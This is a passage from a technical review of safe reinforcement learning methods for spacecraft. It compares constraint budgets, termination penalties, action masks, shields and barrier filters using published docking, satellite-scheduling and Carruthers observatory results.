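For example, with a budget of 0.1 and a step size of 0.5, an average cost of 2.1 raises $\kappa$ from 0 to 1. If the cost then falls to 0.9, $\kappa$ rises to 1.4, and at a cost of 0.3 it reaches 1.5. Once the cost drops to 0.05, below the budget, $\kappa$ falls to 1.475.

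In the debris task, the average in step 5 covers stored states from all parts of an episode. Training therefore limits the average cost remaining from those states, which is not quite the same as the cost of a whole episode. The reward also retains a fixed penalty of 0.5 points per obstacle per step, so a violation lowers the reward even when $\kappa$ is zero. This penalty is small, since it would take 200 such penalties to cancel the 100 points for reaching the goal.

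The designers aim for a tiny positive collision budget, although zero would be ideal. Costs are never negative, so with a budget of zero the multiplier could rise but never fall, and a policy with even occasional violations would eventually face a penalty so large that it would learn to stay put.

### Why the optimal policy spends its budget

In the keep-out example, a policy that takes the straight route at random in a fraction $p$ of episodes has an expected return of $8 + 2p$ and an expected cost of $p$. With a budget of 0.1, the best policy has $p = 0.1$ and flies through the zone in one episode out of ten, because each trip adds two points to the return. A constrained Markov decision process thus permits violations up to the budget, and the optimal policy uses the whole budget whenever violations increase the return.

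The Lagrangian here is $8 + 2p - \kappa(p - 0.1)$, which equals 8.2 for every value of $p$ when $\kappa = 2$. As $\kappa$ rises past 2, the best policy switches from always flying through the zone to never doing so. The multiplier therefore hovers around 2 while the policy can swing between these two behaviors. The average cost over the later stages of training may match the budget, yet the final saved network could fly through the zone in every episode. Neural networks usually change more gradually, but designers should still measure the cost of the exact network they plan to fly.

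The final value of the multiplier is the rate at which the return would increase as the violation budget is raised. Here, raising the budget by 0.1 violations per episode would increase the return by 0.2 points.

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, builds the constraint into each update. It uses data from the current policy to predict how a small change would affect the reward and the cost, then picks the change with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost fits the budget. If no small change would bring the cost within the budget, it takes a step aimed only at reducing the cost. The predictions are accurate only close to the current policy, so *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues, 2026) describes CPO's guarantee as near-satisfaction of the constraint at each update.

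Lagrangian training often starts with a low multiplier and many constraint violations, which are harmless in a simulator but can do real damage on laboratory hardware. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* defines the goal of safe reinforcement learning as meeting safety constraints during both training and deployment.

Penalised PPO charges only for the part of the cost that exceeds the budget. In simplified form it maximises

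$$J_R(\pi) - \kappa \max\big(0,\; J_C(\pi) - b\big)$$

with a fixed $\kappa$. If $\kappa$ is larger than the true price of the constraint, the maximum of this expression is the solution of the constrained problem itself, so the designer needs a weight that is large enough but does not have to find the exact one. The keep-out example shows the difference:

| Method | What it maximises | Share of episodes that enter the zone |
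|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty, $\lambda = 1.5$ | $8 + 0.5p$ | 100% |
| Fixed penalty, $\lambda = 3$ | $8 - p$ | 0% |
| Budget, $b = 0.1$ | $8 + 2p$ with $p \le 0.1$ | 10% |
| Penalised PPO, $\kappa = 3$ | $8 + 2p - 3\max(0,\, p - 0.1)$ | 10% |

An engineer would clearly want the result in the second row for a keep-out zone around a crewed station. The results in the last two rows make better use of a limit that a spacecraft can occasionally exceed without harm, such as a preferred temperature range.

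### What an expected cost hides

A budget of 0.1 violations per episode does not specify how violations are spread across episodes. A policy can meet it by breaking the rule ten times in one episode out of 100 and never in the other 99. The table shows three patterns over 1,000 episodes, all with the same expected number of violations per episode.

| Pattern | Mean over all episodes | Mean of the worst 5% | Mean of the worst 1% | Worst 0.1% |
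|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 episodes with 1 violation | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 episodes with 10 violations | 0.1 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 episode with 100 violations | 0.1 | 2 | 10 | 100 |

The expected cost is the same whether 100 violations happen in one episode or are spread one each across 100 episodes, but the harm can differ. If a violation is a second of slightly excessive wheel speed, 100 in one episode may damage the wheel, while one in each of 100 episodes may do nothing. If a violation is a collision, spreading them out is far worse, because it means losing 100 spacecraft instead of one.

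Discounting can loosen the budget further. In Lu and colleagues' version, the factor $\gamma^t$ applies to costs as well as rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a violation at step 300 counts as about 0.05 of one at the start, so twenty of these late violations fit into a budget meant for one. In a docking approach, the spacecraft is closest to the target during these late steps. A designer who wants to limit the number of violations should leave costs undiscounted or set their discount factor very close to 1.

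A constraint on conditional value at risk (CVaR) limits the average cost of the worst episodes instead of all of them. For the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes, with total cost $C$,

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_\nu \left\{ \nu + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, C - \nu)\big] \right\}.$$

The number $\nu$ marks roughly where the worst episodes begin, and training can adjust it along with the policy. Only the first of the table's three rows would meet a limit of 1 on the worst 5% of episodes.

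CVaR is still an average, and it cannot distinguish the last two rows unless $\alpha$ is below 1%. At that level, the estimate uses fewer than ten episodes from a batch of 1,000, so it is very noisy. This makes a rare disaster hard to constrain with CVaR unless the simulator produces it more often than it would happen in reality.

### Ending the reward when a limit breaks

Another approach penalizes a violation at the step where it occurs. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues use it to train a 150 kg servicer with two arms to capture a tumbling cube of unknown mass. The servicer approaches, presses a disc against each of two opposite faces and stops the rotation, holding the cube only by friction. They argue that a budget is unsuitable here because it would let the policy exceed the contact-force limit on impact and compensate later, even though a single excessive force could break the target or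 knock it away.

Their method, Constraints as Terminations, turns each violation into a chance of losing all later reward. At every step, the program does the following:

1. It computes $c_i^+$, the amount by which the state or action exceeds limit $i$, or zero if the limit holds.
2. It divides this by $c_i^{\max}$, a running average of the largest recent violations of the same limit. This puts newtons and metres per second on a common scale from 0 to 1.
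3. It multiplies the result by $p_i$, the highest termination probability that the designer allows for that limit.
4. It takes the largest value over all the limits:

$$\delta = \max_i \; p_i \,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\, 0,\, 1\right)$$

5. It multiplies the current reward and everything after it by $1 - \delta$.

After most violations, the simulation continues, but the learning algorithm counts the remaining reward as if the episode had ended with probability $\delta$. A collision with the servicer's body has $p_i = 1$ and does end the episode. The value of $p_i$ is 0.9 for excessive contact force, 0.6 for thruster force and 0.25 for joint torque.

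A violation removes a share of the future reward, so the penalty scales with the reward, and doubling every reward doesn't change the balance between earning reward and avoiding violations. The rewards must be positive, because a policy that expects only losses for the rest of the episode benefits from ending it early, much as some agents in the inspection task left the permitted area to avoid further fuel penalties. The debris task described above penalizes the spacecraft at every step for being away from its goal, so it would need a different reward before it could use terminations.

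Taking the maximum prevents many small violations from adding up to an overwhelming penalty, which Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues consider an advantage. But while the servicer is pressing far too hard, also exceeding the joint-torque limit does not increase the penalty.

The scaling in step 2 can fail when a task has several phases. During capture, the servicer's body should move at no more than 0.01 m/s, but on the approach it travels at about 0.1 m/s. If the same limit applies throughout, the approach produces violations of 0.09 m/s in every batch, and these set the scale. Exceeding the limit by 0.01 m/s during capture then counts as only $0.01/0.09 \approx 0.11$, which with $p_i = 0.25$ gives a termination probability of about 0.03.

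Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues conclude that the limit barely penalizes drift during capture. That is fair for a brief drift, but the policy makes 50 decisions a second, so it would still lose about three quarters of the later reward if the drift lasted a full second. They replace the single limit with a loose one of 0.08 m/s, which always applies, and a strict one of 0.01 m/s, which applies only while the arms touch the target. The strict limit has its own scale, so with $p_i = 0.5$ the same drift gives a termination probability of about 0.5. When they trained with the single limit for comparison, that limit failed as they had predicted.

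The trained policy succeeded in 99.5% of 1,000 simulated captures, and the target never hit the servicer's body. Contact force exceeded its limit in 0.27% of steps, an average of about four of the 1,500 steps in each episode. These violations occurred during the first press against the target, the moment the method was meant to protect. The servicer exceeded the strict limits on its own motion more often, in 1.43% of steps for speed and 2.99% for rotation. When the target tumbled up to 2.6 times faster than in training, the servicer exceeded the rotation limit in 37.65% of steps.

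These numbers are for the network combined with software that scales down every arm command while the target is far away. Without this scaling, a random search might produce a controller that earns the approach reward by grabbing the target and pulling it in. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues note that a reward can penalise this behaviour but cannot rule it out.

### Seventeen limits on a docking approach

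*Massively GPU Accelerated Reinforcement Learning with Constraints for Autonomous Spacecraft Docking* (Arora, Lima and Olivares-Mendez, 2026) applies termination to a refuelling mission. The servicer is a 16U CubeSat, a small satellite with the volume of sixteen 10 cm cubes. It has to dock with a client and then hold its orientation while propellant flows between the two vehicles and shifts their common centre of mass. Training runs thousands of simulated approaches in parallel, in which the servicer can move and rotate in any direction.

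The docking phase has seventeen limits, which come from ESA's guidelines for close-proximity operations, the vehicles' interfaces and the available resources. One keeps the servicer inside a cone-shaped corridor with a half-angle of 30°, and another lowers the permitted closing speed as the distance shrinks. During training, violating a limit can end the simulated run, with a probability that depends on the size of the violation.

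Enforcement starts weak and grows to full strength over the first half of training. An untrained policy breaks limits constantly, so full enforcement from the start would end most runs long before the servicer came near the client, and the policy would rarely receive the reward for docking. Over the same period, the conditions for a successful capture become stricter.

Arora and colleagues compare the result with a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard controller that minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and squared control effort. The LQR follows a reference path that slows the servicer as it approaches.

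| | Learned policy | LQR |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes that end in capture | 78.7 ± 21.1% | 100% |
| Violations | A third of the LQR's aggregate rate | Limits that its cost cannot express broken on 33.1% of steps |

If both violation figures use the same measure, the learned policy breaks a limit on about 11% of steps, which is a large improvement but still far from compliance.

The published spread of 21.1 percentage points more likely describes differences between training runs than between single episodes. Each episode either ends in capture or does not, so a success rate of 78.7% would give a standard deviation of about 41 points across episodes. If the spread is between runs, the same method can produce one network that captures almost every time and another that succeeds in little more than half its attempts. A mission would fly only one network, so its engineers could train several and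 keep the best, provided they then tested it on new episodes.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how each controller fails. If a servicer misses a capture but stays within its limits, it can back off and try again. If attempts were independent, at least one of three would succeed about 99% of the time, though the retries would use extra propellant. But attempts by one policy in similar conditions are unlikely to be independent, because a network that fails once may fail again in the same way. The LQR always docks, but that does little to offset its violations if they include leaving the corridor near the client.

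An aggregate violation rate over seventeen limits is not enough to settle this, because it counts a slight excess of speed at long range the same as a dangerous approach angle at close range. A mission team would also need the violation rate for each limit, the size of the largest violation, and the number of episodes with any violation.

The comparison also favours the learned policy because the policy trained on all seventeen limits, whereas the LQR's quadratic cost cannot represent some of them. Comparing the policy with an optimiser that includes the limits when it computes each command would be a harder test of what learning adds.

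In flight, the controller is a single network with 75,273 parameters, which takes up about 300 kilobytes at standard precision. It needs no reference path and solves no optimisation problem on board. It also has no supervisory monitor, so nothing stops a command that violates a constraint from reaching the thrusters. Measurements of the policy alone therefore also apply to the complete controller, since the two are identical here. For the fuel-transfer phase, Arora and colleagues report that combining the reaction wheels of both vehicles gives a manoeuvre window of between 6.0 and 6.7 seconds.

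### Debris, faults and lunar daylight

Other spacecraft studies use the constrained formulation for very different decisions. In 2024, Mu and colleagues used penalised PPO to plan short thruster burns that avoid several pieces of debris while the spacecraft continues its normal work. The number of nearby pieces varies, so they added a recurrent network, which reads a list of any length one item at a time. According to *Spacecraft Safe Proximity Policy Based on Graph Neural Network Safe Reinforcement Learning*, this significantly reduced how often the spacecraft violated its collision constraint. A budget on expected cost should reduce the frequency of violations, but for collisions, the number that remain matters more than the size of the reduction.

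*Safe reinforcement learning based agile satellite attitude control for non-cooperative target tracking* (Lu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) trains a satellite with faulty actuators to keep a moving object in view. It divides the task into three stages and includes forbidden pointing zones and limits on turning rate and torque. A diagnosis module gives the policy estimates of each actuator's lost effectiveness and unwanted torque. In simulation, the satellite tracked its target accurately despite the faults.

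The stated aim is to minimise the risk of violations, and the formulation can offer no more than that. A wrong fault estimate can also cause a violation. If the module classifies a weakened wheel as healthy, the policy may begin a turn too fast to stop before a forbidden zone.

Daylight and power are scarce on the Moon. Lu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *A constrained reinforcement learning approach for strict constraint task planning*, plan the work of rovers for a research station near the south pole. How long a drive will take and how much material a rover will collect can't be predicted exactly. *Safe reinforcement learning task planning with uncertain duration* describes a similar problem in more detail. The rovers move, charge, and collect, deliver and receive material, and they must do everything except charging in daylight. The policy chooses each next step based on the task's expected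 duration and the time and power left, to deliver as much material as possible.

Lu and colleagues' review lists three mechanisms in the south-pole study: a Lagrangian, reward penalties and action masks, which remove forbidden choices before the policy selects one. Uncertain durations are a good reason to combine them. A mask can remove a delivery certain to run past sunset. If a delivery has a 5% chance of running late, forbidding it might leave the rover idle for most of the day. An expected penalty instead lets the policy weigh that chance against the material the rover would deliver.

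### When to choose these methods

Constraints in the training objective work best when the mission needs to limit an average, such as propellant use across a fleet or gradual wear on a wheel. They also suit tasks where a filter would have little information. To correct a command before contact, for example, a filter would have to predict the force on a target whose mass and surface nobody has measured. Constraints in the objective also add no computation in flight, which matters on a small satellite.

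The choice of method depends on what the designer can specify. A fixed penalty is enough when the designer knows how much reward a violation should cancel, as with a late image. If the designer knows only how much violation is tolerable, Lagrangian training or penalised PPO can use that amount as a limit. CPO is worth the extra computation when the policy has to stay close to the limit while it learns. CVaR is better when a few very bad episodes would do more harm than many slightly bad ones. Terminations can handle many limits in different units that apply at every step.

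None of these methods is enough by itself when a single violation can end the mission. The trained policy may still break the rule in a small share of episodes, and that share is an average that applies only to the starting states and dynamics used in training. Designers can still use these methods to train a policy that rarely comes near a violation, but they also need a mechanism that removes or corrects any remaining dangerous commands.

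## Removing forbidden actions during training

A penalty reduces the reward for a forbidden action, but the policy can still choose it. When a policy picks from a fixed list of actions, such as "charge the battery" or "image target 7", software can instead remove the forbidden ones before each choice, both in training and in operation. This does not work for thrust or torque, which vary continuously and need the safety filters covered in the next section.

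### Action masks

A policy network with a fixed list of actions computes one number per action, called a logit, and a function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. An action mask is a list with $m_a = 1$ for each permitted action and $m_a = 0$ for each forbidden one. AVS Lab's *Shielded training with action masking and action replacement*, a spacecraft code example, adds the logarithm of the mask to the logits $\ell_a$:

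$$\ell'_a = \ell_a + \log m_a, \qquad \pi'(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\ell'_a}}{\sum_b e^{\ell'_b}}$$

The logarithm of 1 is 0, so permitted actions keep their logits. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so forbidden actions get a probability of zero and the probabilities of the permitted actions sum to 1.

Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, work through a case with four equally likely actions. Masking the third raises the others from 25% to 33% each. If the policy then takes the first action and earns a reward of 1, training changes the four logits in proportion to

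$$[\,0.67,\; -0.33,\; 0,\; -0.33\,].$$

Without the mask, the third entry would be $-0.25$. Because the mask makes it zero, training neither encourages nor discourages the masked action. Huang and Ontañón prove that this is still the correct gradient for the masked policy, so algorithms such as PPO work with masks.

They also compared masks with penalties in a strategy game where a worker gathers resources. Policies trained with masks earned the full 40 points on maps of every size. Those trained with penalties did so only on the smallest map and averaged 1 point or less on the others, where almost every random action is invalid.

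*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) explains part of this gap. A network uses the same parameters in every state, so learning to avoid an action where it is invalid also makes the action less likely where it is valid. Early in unmasked training on the game Craftax, the probability that the agent would descend a staircase it was standing on fell from 2.3% to below 0.01%. A satellite controller could become unlikely to downlink for the same reason, because downlinking works only during the short periods when a ground station is in view.

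### Building a shield

Some masks need only a lookup, such as one that forbids imaging during a scheduled communications blackout. Others must account for future conditions, because a satellite with its battery at 30% can safely take an image in sunlight but perhaps not just before it enters Earth's shadow. A shield computes the permitted actions from a formal safety rule and a model of how the spacecraft behaves.

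*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) required shields to enforce the rule correctly and restrict the policy as rarely as possible. A shield can mask forbidden actions before the policy chooses, or replace a forbidden choice afterwards. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) derives both versions from the same list of permitted actions. The version that acts afterwards keeps the policy's choice if it is on the list and otherwise offers the permitted actions.

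The satellite of Reed and colleagues has four modes: charging, dumping momentum and two kinds of imaging. They built its shield in five steps:

1. **Coarsen the state.** A full simulation can have thousands of variables. They kept three (turning rate, wheel speed and battery charge) and divided their ranges into 100 regions.
2. **Estimate the transitions.** For each region and mode, they ran the simulator 10,000 times with random values for everything else, such as orientation, and counted where the satellite ended up. That makes four million short simulations.
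3. **Turn the rule into an automaton.** Two automaton states are enough for the limits on battery charge (20%) and wheel speed (80%): "no violation so far" and "violated". Pairing them with the regions gives the states that the shield works with.
4. **Solve for the safe actions.** The program lists, for each state, the actions whose risk of a violation is below a threshold $p$.
5. **Intervene only when needed.** The policy's choice goes ahead if it is on the list. Otherwise the shield substitutes an action that is.

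They tried three ways of doing step 4. Let $U$ be the set of unsafe states. The one-step shield permits an action if the probability of landing in $U$ at the next step is below $p$:

$$\sum_{s' \in U} P(s' \mid s, a) < p$$

Checking only whether the next state is safe is not enough, because that state may have no safe action. The definition that accepted a spacecraft 5 metres from a wall and unable to stop has the same weakness.

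The two-step shield therefore adds every state without a permitted action to $U$ and repeats the test until $U$ stops growing. The states that remain outside $U$ are a coarse, probabilistic version of the control-invariant set.

The Q-optimal shield first computes $V^*(s)$, the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve from state $s$ over a chosen number of steps. It permits an action if

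$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V^*(s') < p.$$

### What the probabilities guarantee

The older construction permits only actions that are safe whatever the environment does. It was too strict for this satellite, so Reed and colleagues set $p$ at 5%.

That threshold applies to each decision. If every decision carried a 5% risk, a satellite would get through 90 decisions without a violation only about 1% of the time. The Q-optimal shield accounts for risk further ahead but has a similar weakness. Suppose an action has a 4% chance of causing a violation and otherwise leaves the satellite perfectly safe. The shield allows this action every time, so a policy can keep taking it until a violation occurs.

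*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the risk over the whole run instead. Its shield keeps the probability of obeying the rule at or above $1-p$ from the starting state, even when the transition probabilities are uncertain. The paper also proves that the shield always leaves the policy at least one action.

Coarsening the state can make a shield too strict. The overall wheel speed does not show which way the wheels are spinning, so the shield can't distinguish turns that slow them down from turns that speed them up, and it has to allow for the worst orientation. Reed and colleagues suspect that this kind of caution is why their three shields behaved almost identically.

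Coarsening can also make a shield too lenient, because each transition probability is an average over a region. If charges of 21% and 39% fall in the same region, the shield permits the same actions at both, even though 21% is much closer to the 20% limit. The guarantee holds for the 100-region model, and for the real satellite only to the extent that the model matches it.

### An early test on an imaging satellite

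Reed and colleagues tested their shields on taking five images in alternating modes, with 1,000 simulations of 90 decisions each. The table shows the results for the two-step shield.

| Training | Shield in the test | Completed the task | Broke a safety limit | Lost the spacecraft | Interventions per completed run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | No | 92.7% | 55.3% | 10.9% | – |
| Task and safety limits | No | 90.9% | 11.7% | 1.4% | – |
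| Task only | Yes | 82.0% | 0.6% | 0% | 13.2 |
| Task and safety limits | Yes | 86.2% | 0.9% | 0% | 3.9 |
| Task and safety limits, with the shield | Yes | 72.6% | 1.2% | 0% | 47.1 |

With any of the three shields, violations fell to between 0.2% and 1.2% of runs and no spacecraft was lost. Including the safety limits in training still helped, because the policy then needed fewer corrections and completed more tasks.

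The policy in the last row, which was trained with a shield, proposed forbidden actions about half the time, even though its reward included the safety limits. The shield replaced these actions without any penalty, so training did little to stop the policy from proposing them. Reed and colleagues concluded that it is best to train with the safety limits but without the shield, and to add the shield afterwards.

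Later work found a way to train with the shield after all. *Safety and Performance Considerations in Shielded Autonomous Spacecraft Tasking* (Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub, 2026) compared several training methods. Policies earned more reward and needed fewer corrections in testing if the shield had replaced their unsafe actions during training and they had received a penalty for each replacement.

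### What shields cost over 90 orbits

A shield that interrupts useful work might lose more images than it saves. In *Performance Evaluation of Shielded Neural Networks for Autonomous Agile Earth Observing Satellites*, Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub measured this by simulating a satellite that chooses between charging, downlinking, dumping momentum and imaging any of the next 32 targets. They trained policies without shields on three-orbit episodes and tested them for 90 orbits, or about six days.

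The tests included Reed and colleagues' three shields and a hand-designed one. The hand-designed shield makes the satellite charge if the battery is too low for the coming eclipse, and dump momentum if any wheel exceeds 70% of its maximum speed.

| Conditions in training | Survived without a shield | Survived with a shield | Actions changed by the handmade shield | Actions changed by the computed shields |
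|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 49.8% | 99.7–100% | 1.5–1.6% | About 6% |
| Stronger outside torque | 76.7% | 100% | 0.75% | Under 3.7% |
| Practically unlimited battery and wheels | 0% | 99.5–100% | 26.8% | About 38% |

The policy in the last row had never needed to charge or dump momentum, and without a shield it lasted 2.4 orbits on average. With a shield, it nearly always survived, and it collected the most reward when there were only 1,000 or 2,000 targets. With more targets it fell behind, because it charged only when the shield forced it to, sometimes while passing over a region full of targets.

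Shields lowered the reward per orbit for the policy trained under normal conditions, but raised the total reward because the satellite kept operating longer. This total was close to that of the unshielded satellites that survived all 90 orbits. Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub conclude that shields reduce performance only slightly.

However, the test may understate how much the shield reduces performance. Each target earned a reward only once, so a satellite that lost time to its shield could catch up later while a faster one ran short of targets. According to AVS Lab's code example, targets became scarce over 90 orbits. The lab's newer test makes a hidden target available whenever the satellite images one.

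Six days is also short compared with a satellite's working life. The handmade shield failed in 0.33% of the six-day runs with the normally trained policy. If that rate stayed constant, about 18% of satellites would fail within a year.

Better training also helps, but it did not replace a shield. In *Improving Robustness of Autonomous Spacecraft Scheduling Using Curriculum Learning*, Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub trained 114 policies without shields, most of them with weakened batteries or stronger disturbances. They tested the policies for up to 355 orbits on a satellite with half the battery capacity, less efficient solar panels and three times the external torque. Policies with ordinary training failed in more than 40% of the longest runs, while the best training method kept failures below 10%. Mantovani and Schaub (2026) report that the improved training reduced failures by 63% in a fleet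 of healthy and degraded satellites.

Every training method produced at least one failure in the longest tests, and the curriculum paper suggests adding a shield. But a shield computed for a healthy battery would have the wrong transition probabilities for a degraded one, so there is good reason to use both curriculum training and a shield.

### The Carruthers scheduler

NASA's Carruthers Geocorona Observatory has used a masked policy in regular operations since its launch in September 2025. The spacecraft orbits near the L1 point between Earth and the Sun and studies the exosphere, the outermost layer of Earth's atmosphere. *Deep RL for Fast Long-Horizon Operations Scheduling on NASA’s Carruthers Geocorona Observatory* (Zhang, Craig and Waldrop) describes the scheduler, which runs on the ground. The policy builds an observing plan of one or two months, which operators check before uploading.

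The camera's sensitivity can change in space, so the camera has to observe stars of known brightness as well as Earth. In the two months after commissioning began, 321 suitable stars were visible, more than the camera had time to observe. Planning each exposure separately would take about 4,300 decisions, each with about 737,000 options. Zhang and colleagues grouped exposures into activity blocks, which are ready-made sequences that the team can check in advance. This reduced the plan to about 900 decisions with 342 options each.

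They enforced the mission's rules in three places:

| Rules | Examples | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | 10 minutes to turn to a new target; 30 seconds to change a filter | Built into the activity blocks |
| Power, heat and blackouts | At most 12 hours per four weeks in the worst permitted power range; no images during a blackout | Action mask |
| Required observations | A set sequence of Earth images every day; a calibration after 21 to 24 hours of Earth imaging | Rewards and penalties |

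The mask removes about 90% of the actions at a typical step. It suits the power rules because they forbid actions. Required observations are harder to enforce with a mask, since removing one action does not ensure that the policy makes the observation in time. A mask could force the observation by removing every other action, but this requires detecting the last moment when the observation can still be made.

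The idle action, which does nothing for 30 seconds, is always available. In early versions, the policy received a penalty every two simulated days based on the calibration error, and it learned to postpone the penalty by choosing the idle action repeatedly.

Standard PPO discounts future rewards by the number of decisions, not by elapsed time, which can favor such stalling. Two days can be filled with about 30 activity blocks or 5,760 idle actions. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty 30 decisions away keeps 74% of its weight, while one 5,760 decisions away keeps practically none. AVS Lab's code example uses a version of PPO that discounts by time, which should remove this incentive.

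Zhang and colleagues instead changed the reward. After the first evaluation, the policy earned points for reducing the calibration error and received a small penalty for every idle action. The mask could not have prevented the stalling, because idling broke none of its rules.

After tuning, 99% of the schedules satisfied every rule. The rest all missed required observations, which the team had left to rewards and penalties. No schedule broke a power limit. PPO without the mask and activity blocks consistently failed to find a valid schedule after the same amount of training.

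To produce the final plan, the trained policy generates 50 schedules and the program keeps the valid one with the lowest calibration error. The team compared this approach with three simpler methods that fill gaps in the plan with stars, chosen either at random or by how much each would reduce the uncertainty.

| Plan | Method | Calibration cost (lower is better) | Time spent on stars |
|---|---|---|---|
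| One month | Best simple method | 268.0 | 51.1% |
| One month | Learned policy | 257.0 | 43.8% |
| Two months | Best simple method | 252.6 | 37.2% |
| Two months | Learned policy | 189.9 | 30.7% |

Compared with the simple methods, the policy reduced the cost by 4% over one month and 25% over two, and left more time for observing Earth. The simple methods also needed manual adjustments to produce valid plans. However, they add stars one at a time, and the policy was not compared with a conventional optimiser using the same activity blocks, so the results show that the policy is useful but not that the problem needed reinforcement learning.

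### Retraining when the rules change

A policy trained for one set of power limits and blackouts may plan badly under another, so researchers often train on many variations. Zhang and colleagues instead train a new policy whenever the rules change, which takes about five hours on one workstation, plus half an hour to generate the schedules.

In a rehearsal before launch, a large blackout moved by three days, which invalidated a plan covering several weeks, and the science team had twelve hours to replace it. They changed only the blackout times in the mask, and the system produced a valid schedule in about six hours without manual corrections. Changes to the power budget and exposure times in the weeks before delivery had previously taken days of manual work.

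Retraining adds the new situation to the policy's training distribution. This works only if people know what has changed, can describe it in the simulator and have six hours to retrain the policy. A docking spacecraft cannot wait that long if a thruster sticks when it is 20 metres from its target. If solar panels degrade without anyone noticing, a retrained policy will repeat the old mistake.

Being able to check the plan matters at least as much. A schedule is a finite list of activities with fixed times, so software can check it against every rule before the spacecraft carries it out. At Carruthers, the mission and science teams each validate the schedule independently. An onboard policy reacts to events as they happen, so there is no complete plan to inspect beforehand. The Carruthers record is therefore good evidence for the policy, mask and checks together, but little evidence of how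 the policy would behave alone.

### Where masks and shields fall short

A mask enforces only the rules someone has written into it, using the numbers they supplied. Carruthers' power limits come from models made before launch. If the panels produce less power than those models predict, a schedule can satisfy every limit and still drain the battery.

Sometimes no action satisfies the rules, and the program then needs a fallback. In AVS Lab's code example, an empty list of allowed actions makes every action available again, so the protection disappears in the states where it is most needed. The example's handmade shield always leaves one action, but an engineer who replaced it with a stricter mask could trigger this fallback without realising. Reed and colleagues' simpler shields have a better default, which is to steer back towards the safe set.

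Even an idle action can be unsafe. Carruthers' rules assume that the spacecraft keeps pointing at its last target while it waits, so idle time counts towards the power limits. A mask with an idle option must therefore permit an activity only if that activity leaves enough margin to idle afterwards.

A policy trained with a mask may also learn nothing about the masked actions, since training does not change their logits directly. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, the policies kept 84% of their score on the smallest map but only 43% on the largest.

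Zabounidis and colleagues found a far worse drop in Craftax, where their best conventional masked policy scored 45.6 with the mask and −0.9 without it. They then trained the same network to both choose actions and predict which ones were valid. Using its own predictions in place of the true mask, it scored 43.2. These results come from games, and the drop may differ in size for a spacecraft. But engineers who rely on a mask should also test the policy without it, so that they know what would happen if the mask failed.

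### When to choose masks and shields

These methods suit high-level decisions, such as which target to image or when to charge, where the options form a list and the rules depend on quantities that the spacecraft or its operators can measure. A plain mask is enough if software can check the rule for each action. A shield is worth the extra work if an action that is harmless now can make a later violation unavoidable, provided that a few variables are enough to describe the danger. With many more variables, there are too many regions to simulate.

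Masks and shields also combine well with the methods of the previous section. Lu and colleagues warn against ranking the ways of handling constraints by how much safety they guarantee, because each covers a different part of the problem. For Carruthers, the mask protects the spacecraft while rewards and penalties encourage the required observations. In Reed and colleagues' tests, the policy that had learned the safety limits needed less than a third as many corrections as the one that had not.

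## Correcting commands during training, and what the policy then learns

Safety filters check and correct commands that vary continuously, such as thrust and torque. Designers can add a filter to a finished policy, or run one throughout training so that even an untrained policy does no damage. A policy trained with a filter learns to fly with its mistakes corrected, and it may fly badly once the corrections stop.

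### Two kinds of filter

A switching filter, called a simplex filter in aerospace papers, has a backup controller. At each step, the filter predicts where the policy's command would take the spacecraft. If the predicted state lies in the control-invariant set, the filter lets the command through. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over, for example by braking.

An explicit filter checks whether a state is in that set with a formula, such as one for braking distance. An implicit filter instead simulates the backup controller from the predicted state and accepts the command if the whole simulated flight obeys the constraints. In a pendulum-balancing task that Hamilton and colleagues used alongside docking, the simulation covers up to 100 steps. Simulation saves engineers from deriving a formula but takes more computation. An implicit filter also rejects any state that its backup controller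 cannot handle, even if another controller could.

A barrier filter changes the command only as much as needed to keep the spacecraft safe. If the policy commands slightly too much thrust, the filter reduces it slightly. Aerospace papers call this an active set invariance filter (ASIF), and it too can work from a formula or a forecast.

### The barrier condition

A control barrier function $h(s)$ is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, like the margins described earlier. Suppose the spacecraft moves according to

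$$\dot{s} = f(s) + g(s)\,u,$$

where $f$ is its motion without any command and $g$ describes the effect of the command $u$. The barrier condition limits how fast the margin may shrink:

$$\dot{h} = \nabla h(s)\cdot\big(f(s) + g(s)\,u\big) \;\ge\; -\alpha\, h(s)$$

When the margin is large, the right-hand side is very negative and almost any command satisfies the condition. At the edge of the safe set, $h$ is zero and the condition does not allow the margin to shrink. A spacecraft that always meets the condition keeps a margin of at least $h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, which never reaches zero. The smaller $\alpha$ is, the earlier the spacecraft has to slow down as it approaches the limit. In the general theory, any strictly increasing function of $h$ that is zero at $h = 0$ can replace $\alpha h$.

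The filter then solves

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{u} \lVert u - u_{\text{policy}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to the barrier condition and the actuator limits.}$$

Each constraint adds its own barrier condition. The resulting problem is a quadratic program, because the quantity to minimise is quadratic in $u$ and the barrier conditions are linear in $u$. Computers can solve small quadratic programs fast enough to solve one at every control step.

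### One correction, step by step

Take the docking speed limit from the earlier section, $h = 0.2 + c\,d - v$ with $c = 0.002054$ per second. The 12 kg chaser is $d = 100$ metres from the target and is moving straight toward it at $v = 0.40$ m/s. Let $\alpha$ be 0.1 per second.

1. The limit at 100 metres is 0.4054 m/s, so the margin is $h = 0.0054$ m/s.
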